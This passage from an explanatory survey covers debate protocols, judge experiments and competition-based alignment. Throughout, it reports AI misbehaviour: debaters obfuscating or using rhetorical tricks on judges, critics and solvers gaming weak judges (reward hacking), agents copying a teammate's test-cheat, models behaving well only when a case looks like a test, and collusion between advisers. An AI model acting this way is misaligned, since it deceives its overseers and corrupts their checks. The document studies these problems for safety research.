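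A dishonest estimator can exploit the second argument even if the claim is true. It rates the claim as false and says that one of the 50 studies is flawed, without saying which. It then gives each study a 98% probability of being sound, so the honest prover can never catch it in an error larger than 0.02 and earns almost nothing. The protocol therefore rejects a true claim. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover from winning whether or not the argument is stable.

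*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) uses the same condition in a simpler protocol. The prover splits a claim into parts and commits to an answer for each. The critic calculates ρ for that split, and the prover loses immediately if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise the critic picks one part at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the process repeats until a person checks a single small claim. If the prover says 66 studies support its claim when a majority don't, at least 17 of those 66 statements are false, so a random pick finds a false one about a quarter of the time. After d levels, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d.

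These are the guaranteed chances for arguments with three levels:

| Each claim depends on | ρ | Chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 studies, with 66 in favour | About 4 | 1 in 64 | 190 |
| Ten facts, all of which must be true | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A majority of 99 studies, with 50 in favour | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | 370,000 |

With 99 studies at each level, the whole argument would contain about 970,000 smallest claims, so 190 runs is far fewer than checking every claim would take. The guarantee holds for every individual question, not just on average, and honesty is each model's best strategy whatever the other one does. Obfuscation also stops working, because the critic never needs to know which parts are false.

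Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better than ρ^d as long as human judgment can only be queried. Their count includes both the questions that people answer and the critic's own predictions of human judgment. In the invoice example, a total is right only if both halves are right, so ρ is 2. Over 20 levels, a critic that picks halves at random has one chance in a million of finding the wrong invoice, which is no better than checking a single invoice at random. The earlier critic succeeded because it could add up each half itself. Long exact calculations therefore need a critic that can locate errors, while random picking suits conclusions based on plenty of independent evidence. *Avoiding Obfuscation* suggests a similar division, in which the debaters prove their mathematical subclaims in the proof checker Lean and debate only the fuzzier ones.

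### Proofs with one prover

In a classical interactive proof, the judge asks one untrusted model, the prover, a series of random questions, and a false claim almost always leads to a wrong answer somewhere. This also works for everything in PSPACE, but only if both sides have the whole calculation in exact mathematical form, and human judgment doesn't come in that form. When a calculation consults an oracle, no single-prover method works in every case, because the result may depend on all of the oracle's answers, and the judge would then have to check each one.

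*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, July 2026) identifies two exceptions. In the first, the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose changing any 5% of the human judgments in a long assessment can't alter its conclusion. To lie about the conclusion, a prover would have to falsify more than 5% of the judgments, and 59 random checks would find a false one with 95% probability. The rest of the protocol checks that the prover asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly.

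The second exception is an oracle that can be written as a low-degree polynomial. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so checking one random point usually exposes a false one. Any database can be converted into this form, so a model could prove it had used a database correctly while the judge looked up just one value. Nobody has such a polynomial for human judgment. The single-query method also protects only against provers limited to polynomial time, and both exceptions require an exact description of the calculation in advance.

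Chen and colleagues see their work as a way to avoid the doubtful assumptions that both debaters are equally capable and that one argues for the truth. Their robust version assumes instead that few human answers are wrong. They suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority's answer. This removes careless mistakes but not mistakes that most people share.

### How well human judges do

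In most experiments, people read a whole debate and pick a winner, without the rules that narrow a dispute to one checkable claim. The results are therefore better evidence about human judgment than about the protocols above.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. By design, about half of the judges started with the wrong general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for an assigned answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

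Debate clearly helped, but 57.6% isn't far above a coin toss. If such judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote among about 115 of them would be right 95% of the time. But real people share misconceptions, and when a question misleads most of them, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The best group method in the study, a weighted vote, reached 65.3%.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percentage points, to 70.1%, while hearing from only one side lowered it by 1.3 points.

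Trained debaters would also look for tricks that work on people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about detective stories, in which one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four kinds of trick ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, though none was statistically significant by itself. Liu and colleagues had kept only tricks that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. A model trained on thousands of verdicts could well find stronger tricks.

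### Model judges and training

Most training would need so many verdicts that a weaker AI model would have to judge instead of a person. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell with debate, from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop may be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles, with the stronger model of each pair as debater and the weaker one as judge. In three pairs, adding a critic brought a gain of 7 to 16 points on a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairs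 are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a debate, developers can easily measure whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks the criticism.

Some of the gains may come from using more computation to check answers. *VeRA* (2026) used debate to classify 195 candidate answers. Of the answers accepted through debate, 92.5% were correct, compared with 55.1% of those accepted by a single judge. Debate used up to 25 model calls per answer, while the single judge used one.

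*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In debate training, where the same model also played a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high. Training with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The stability is probably more valuable than the extra two points, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so when to stop training.

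But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem, even when the solution was right. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but sometimes cut a useful explanation short. Kenton and colleagues expect models in debate training to exploit the judge unless developers add similar restrictions.

Even a judge who is rarely wrong can cause many extra mistakes in training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that a winning strategy for the honest side is useless if the models never learn it. They model debaters who don't know the judge's standards and must infer them from its verdicts. For some problems, a learner that would make d mistakes with a perfect judge makes on the order of dk mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. With d = 20, 100 wrong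 verdicts could lead to around 2,000 mistakes, ignoring constants. A learner shown the answers directly, with 100 of them wrong, could keep its total to about 165. They also construct problems that competing debaters never learn to solve, but that two cooperating debaters would solve after a fixed number of mistakes.

### Which alignment questions suit debate

Debate works best on questions where a dispute can end in something a person can look up or test. For example, Alice may want to know whether a code change could delete customer data. The critic names an input that would trigger a deletion, the assistant says a library function blocks it, and the critic replies that the live system runs an older version of the library. Alice only has to check the version number. Debate also suits questions that depend on a lot of separate evidence, such as whether an earlier release harmed users, if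 the evidence isn't finely balanced.

Only some claims about fairness in hiring can be checked. Alice can check a claim that the program gave different scores to two applicants with the same record. But she can't look up whether a gap in employment should count against someone, so a debate on that question can only show what people would judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions of this sort and couldn't calculate the judges' accuracy because there was no answer key.

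Narrowing a dispute to one sentence doesn't help when an explanation is misleading even though every sentence in it is true. Debate also fails if the critic is much weaker than the assistant. Using the same model as both assistant and critic makes the two equally capable, but it also gives them the same blind spots. A debate tests only the answer, so an assistant could win every debate and still misbehave when it isn't in one.

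Alice could reduce that last risk by requiring a debate before any irreversible command. Only about two of her assistant's 2,000 daily commands are irreversible. When the argument for a command has three levels and ρ is 4, the protocol of Li and colleagues needs 190 runs, and Alice checks one small claim at the end of each run. At ten seconds per claim, checking both commands would take her about an hour a day.

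## Relying on several imperfect models

Debate rewards a model for winning an argument, but companies that sell AI models often care more about what users do afterwards, such as which product they buy. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study models with aims of this kind in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They prove that a user can do almost as well as with a perfectly aligned model, even if nobody offers one, provided that the available models are misaligned in different ways and their developers compete. This approach avoids the work of bringing every pair of models into agreement.

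### Biases that cancel out

Their example is a doctor who consults models built by drug companies. Each model wants patients to do well but also favours its maker's drug. To put numbers on this, suppose there are three drugs, and each is the best choice for a third of patients. The right drug is worth 0.5 to a patient and a wrong one 0.2. Each model adds 0.45 if the doctor prescribes its maker's drug. For a patient who needs drug A, the values are:

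| Doctor prescribes | Patient | A's model | B's model | C's model | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Drug B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Drug C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

B's model ranks drug B above drug A even though the patient needs drug A, so the doctor can't trust it. But the average of the three models' values is always the patient's value plus 0.15, so it ranks the drugs correctly.

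In general, let u(a, y) be the user's utility from action a in situation y, and U_i(a, y) the utility of model i, all between 0 and 1. The convex hull of the models' utilities is the set of all their weighted mixtures. The user is within ε of it, up to a constant c, if there are weights w_i that are never negative and add up to 1, such that

| Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε for every a and y.

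In the example, the weights are equal, c is −0.15, and ε is zero. Nobody has to know the weights, and adding a model cannot increase ε.

The biases don't fully cancel if the doctor can also recommend something no company sells, such as rest. The average bonus is then 0.15 for each drug and zero for rest, so the best choice of c leaves ε at 0.075.

### Guarantees for three kinds of user

Each company decides how its model will converse and then deploys it. The user learns how the models behave, then responds. The theorems hold in every Nash equilibrium, where no company could do better by changing only its own model.

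| What the user does | Further assumption | Guaranteed utility |
|---|---|---|
| Consults all the models and makes the best use of their answers | A single aligned model could teach the user the best action | What an aligned model would provide, minus 2ε |
| Reports honest estimates and chooses with some randomness | The user's and the models' information overlap in a suitable way | The best possible, minus 2ε, an estimation error and ln(number of actions)/λ |
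| Tries out all the models and then uses only the best one | None | What an aligned model would provide, minus 2ε |

The assumption for the case where the user consults every model holds if messages can be long enough to carry all of a model's information. It then doesn't matter which company decides to be helpful.

A user who chooses with some randomness picks each action with probability proportional to e^(λ × estimated utility), so a larger λ means fewer mistakes. The information overlaps in the required way if learning what the models know makes the user's own information less valuable, and vice versa. This guarantee is very weak in practice. With three actions and λ = 11, the randomness can reduce the user's utility by up to 0.1. Keeping the estimation error below another 0.1 would take more than 10^25 rounds of conversation, according to the theorem's formula.

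Trying out the models and picking one is the most realistic case, since companies do roughly this before signing a contract. Alice's company would need about 1,060 cases per assistant to estimate the average value of five coding assistants, with 95% confidence that all five estimates are within 0.05. The trial also has to be representative, because a model that behaves well only when a case looks like a test could win the contract.

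### Why competition makes a model helpful

Suppose the doctor uses the model from drug A's maker, and it recommends drug A for everyone. This advice contains no information, so patients get 0.3 on average instead of the 0.5 they would get with honest advice. If B's maker deployed an honest model, the doctor would switch to it. That would lower the average utility of A's maker from 0.75 to 0.65 but raise that of B's maker from 0.3 to 0.65, because patients would do better and a third of them would get drug B. B's maker therefore has a reason to be honest, so the original situation isn't an equilibrium.

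The general proof works the same way. If an aligned model would improve the user's utility by more than 2ε, it would also raise the weighted average of the companies' utilities. At least one company would then gain by offering such a model, and the user would choose it. In equilibrium, no company can gain by switching, so the user's utility must already be within 2ε of what an aligned model would provide.

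A favourable mixture of advisers may not help if they ignore each other. Collina and colleagues describe a judge whose utility is the sum of a prosecutor's and a defence lawyer's. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who ignores the defence calls every defendant guilty. A defence lawyer who ignores the prosecutor calls every innocent defendant innocent, plus half of the guilty ones, the most the judge will accept. Either way, the judge is right in two thirds of cases, no better than convicting everyone. If the advisers compete, the judge reaches the right verdict every time in every equilibrium.

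*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) shows that a single AI adviser may not help the user at all. In its model, the user judges whether each statement in a list is true and wants as many right answers as possible, while the AI system's objective is to get the user to say "yes" as often as possible. Suppose each statement is true with probability 30%, independently of the others. The AI system recommends "yes" for all the true statements and for enough false ones that exactly half of its "yes" recommendations are right. A user who follows its recommendations gets 70% of the answers right, the same as by always saying "no".

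The adviser can help if the facts are related, but Yachbes and Tardos prove that the user's score can rise by at most half. Someone who would get six out of ten right alone could get at most eight with the adviser's help. Their best example, with six related facts, raises the average from 3.1 right answers to 3.9. These figures are upper limits on how much a selfish adviser can help, and they don't guarantee any help. They strengthen the case for competition but don't measure its benefits.

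### How close real mixtures come

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of models match people better than the best single model does.

| Data | "User" | Models | Squared error of the best mixture, compared with the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ethical scenarios from the ETHICS dataset | GPT-4.1 mini, told to judge like an ordinary person | The same model with 100 rewordings of that prompt | 52% lower |
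| Film ratings from MovieLens | The average human rating | 100 rewordings of a prompt to rate films like an average viewer | 71% lower |
| US opinion polls | 50 real people per survey | Nine language models | Lower in all four surveys shown, with weights that could add up to any total |

The mixture has to be the right one. On MovieLens, the simple average of all the models did worse than the best single model.

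The ETHICS result says little about human values, because the "user" is the same language model as the "companies". It mainly shows that mixing can remove the effects of a prompt's wording. The result was similar when the researchers used more varied characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst. The opinion polls are the best evidence, since they involve real people and separately developed models. But a mixture can beat every single model and still be a poor match. A 52% lower squared error means that the typical error is only about 31% lower, and the theorems need a limit on the largest error, not the typical one. (The proof for a user who picks one model needs the limit only for outcomes that could arise in equilibrium or with an aligned model.)

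The researchers also computed equilibria for small games with up to six companies. The user's utility never fell below the guarantee, though in a few games it equaled it. Adding a second company usually raised the user's utility substantially. The user had no private information in these games and only one message was allowed, so they test the theory's calculations more than whether it applies to realistic settings.

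### When models err in the same direction

Using several models can't cancel out a bias they all share. Suppose every drug company gains 0.2 from any prescription, whoever makes the drug. Half of patients get 0.8 from a drug and 0.4 from rest, and the other half get 0.5 from the drug and 0.6 from rest. Every company's model recommends the drug for everyone. The doctor can't tell the two groups apart, so the best option is to follow the advice. Patients then get 0.65 on average, instead of the 0.7 they would get if each group received its better treatment. No company would gain by being more honest. If developers all train their coding assistants on human approval, a similar problem could arise, since each assistant might learn to say a task is finished when it isn't.

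Collina and colleagues suggest that mixtures may work because developers all aim for the same target, with random errors. If those errors are independent and average out to zero, a simple average of enough models will be close to what the user wants. But with three actions and 1,000 situations, their formula requires about 585 models to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% confidence, far more than the number of serious developers. And if the errors of every two models had a correlation of 0.26, averaging any number of models would reduce the variance no more than averaging about four independent ones.

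That figure comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, who tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ on false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models that each accept 20% of false claims will both accept the same false claim 4% of the time if their errors are independent, and 8.2% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.26. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the activity another way. They also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading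 AI judges provides only about as much information as two independent votes.

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

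These studies measure factual mistakes, whereas the convex hull condition concerns the models' aims. If every medical model wrongly believes that a drug is safe, the doctor's aims can still lie inside the convex hull of the models' aims. The guarantee then holds but is less useful, because an aligned model with the same false belief would also recommend the drug. Shared factual errors are therefore only indirect evidence of shared aims, though similar training data could easily cause both.

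Errors can also spread between models as they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. If three agents cheat independently 7% of the time, all three cheat in about one case in 3,000, whereas at a 94% rate all three cheat in most cases.

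Cheating spread between agents even when a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer approved only one cheat out of 172, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the reviewed cheat cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

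Most of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all used the same kind of task. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test every time, so a mixed team may be safer than copies of one model. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also describes real incidents in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread between agents. It adds that these agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat, so the strength of the effect is unclear.

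In the game that Collina and colleagues analyse, the user talks to each model privately. But they also propose showing the most promising answer to the other models and asking them to criticise it. Vaid's results suggest collecting independent answers first, because a model that has seen another's shortcut may copy it.

### Collusion and computation

In a Nash equilibrium, no company can gain by acting alone, but several companies could gain by acting together. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports stable outcomes in randomly generated games where every adviser did better than by revealing everything. The convex hull condition limits the harm from this kind of collusion. If every company in the mixture prefers a secret deal to honest advice, the weighted average of their utilities is also higher under the deal, so the deal can lower the user's utility by at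 most 2ε.

Payments between companies remove this protection. Suppose the right drug is worth 0.4 and a wrong one 0.25, and the bonus is 0.6 for A's maker but only 0.1 for the other two. The biases still cancel if the model from A's maker gets a sixth as much weight as each of the others. But compared with honest advice, prescribing drug A for everyone would gain its maker 0.3, while the other two would each lose about 0.13. A's maker could pay them both enough to agree and still profit, while patients would lose 0.1 on average.

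The companies may also be unable to find an equilibrium. Hossain and colleagues prove that it's NP-hard for an adviser to work out even a nearly optimal response to one other adviser. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as finding one in an arbitrary two-player game. An equilibrium is easy to find if the user has a single best action in every situation and the advisers can send enough different messages, because they can then reveal that action.

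The hardness matters less for a user who picks one model, because the proof requires only that no company could gain by switching to what an aligned model would do, rather than a full equilibrium. But some company must know how to make that switch. Competition can therefore lead a company to build an aligned model when it could but would rather not. Competition helps much less if nobody knows how to build one, although Collina and colleagues suggest that their theory could also cover misalignment caused by technical difficulty.

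### Many users

The results so far are for a single user, or for many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends them to users with different preferences. Every user gets a similar guarantee if three conditions hold: companies can adapt their models to each person; each company's utility is roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user; and each user's utility is close to a weighted mixture of the companies' parts for that user.

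The guarantee can fail if each company has to offer everyone the same model, as with open-weight models. Suppose one company gains a little when Alice is well informed but loses more when Bob is, and a rival has the same preferences with Alice and Bob swapped. Neither company can inform one user without informing the other, so neither informs anyone. With personalised models, each company would inform the user it gains from informing, and both users would benefit. A stronger condition can protect users of a shared model, but its errors in fitting the opinion-poll data are about 40% larger.

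The follow-up also allows companies to know different things, but then the guarantee covers only what every company in the mixture knows. If only drug A's maker has the trial data showing that the drug damages the liver, no rival can give the doctor that information, so competition doesn't force A's maker to reveal it.
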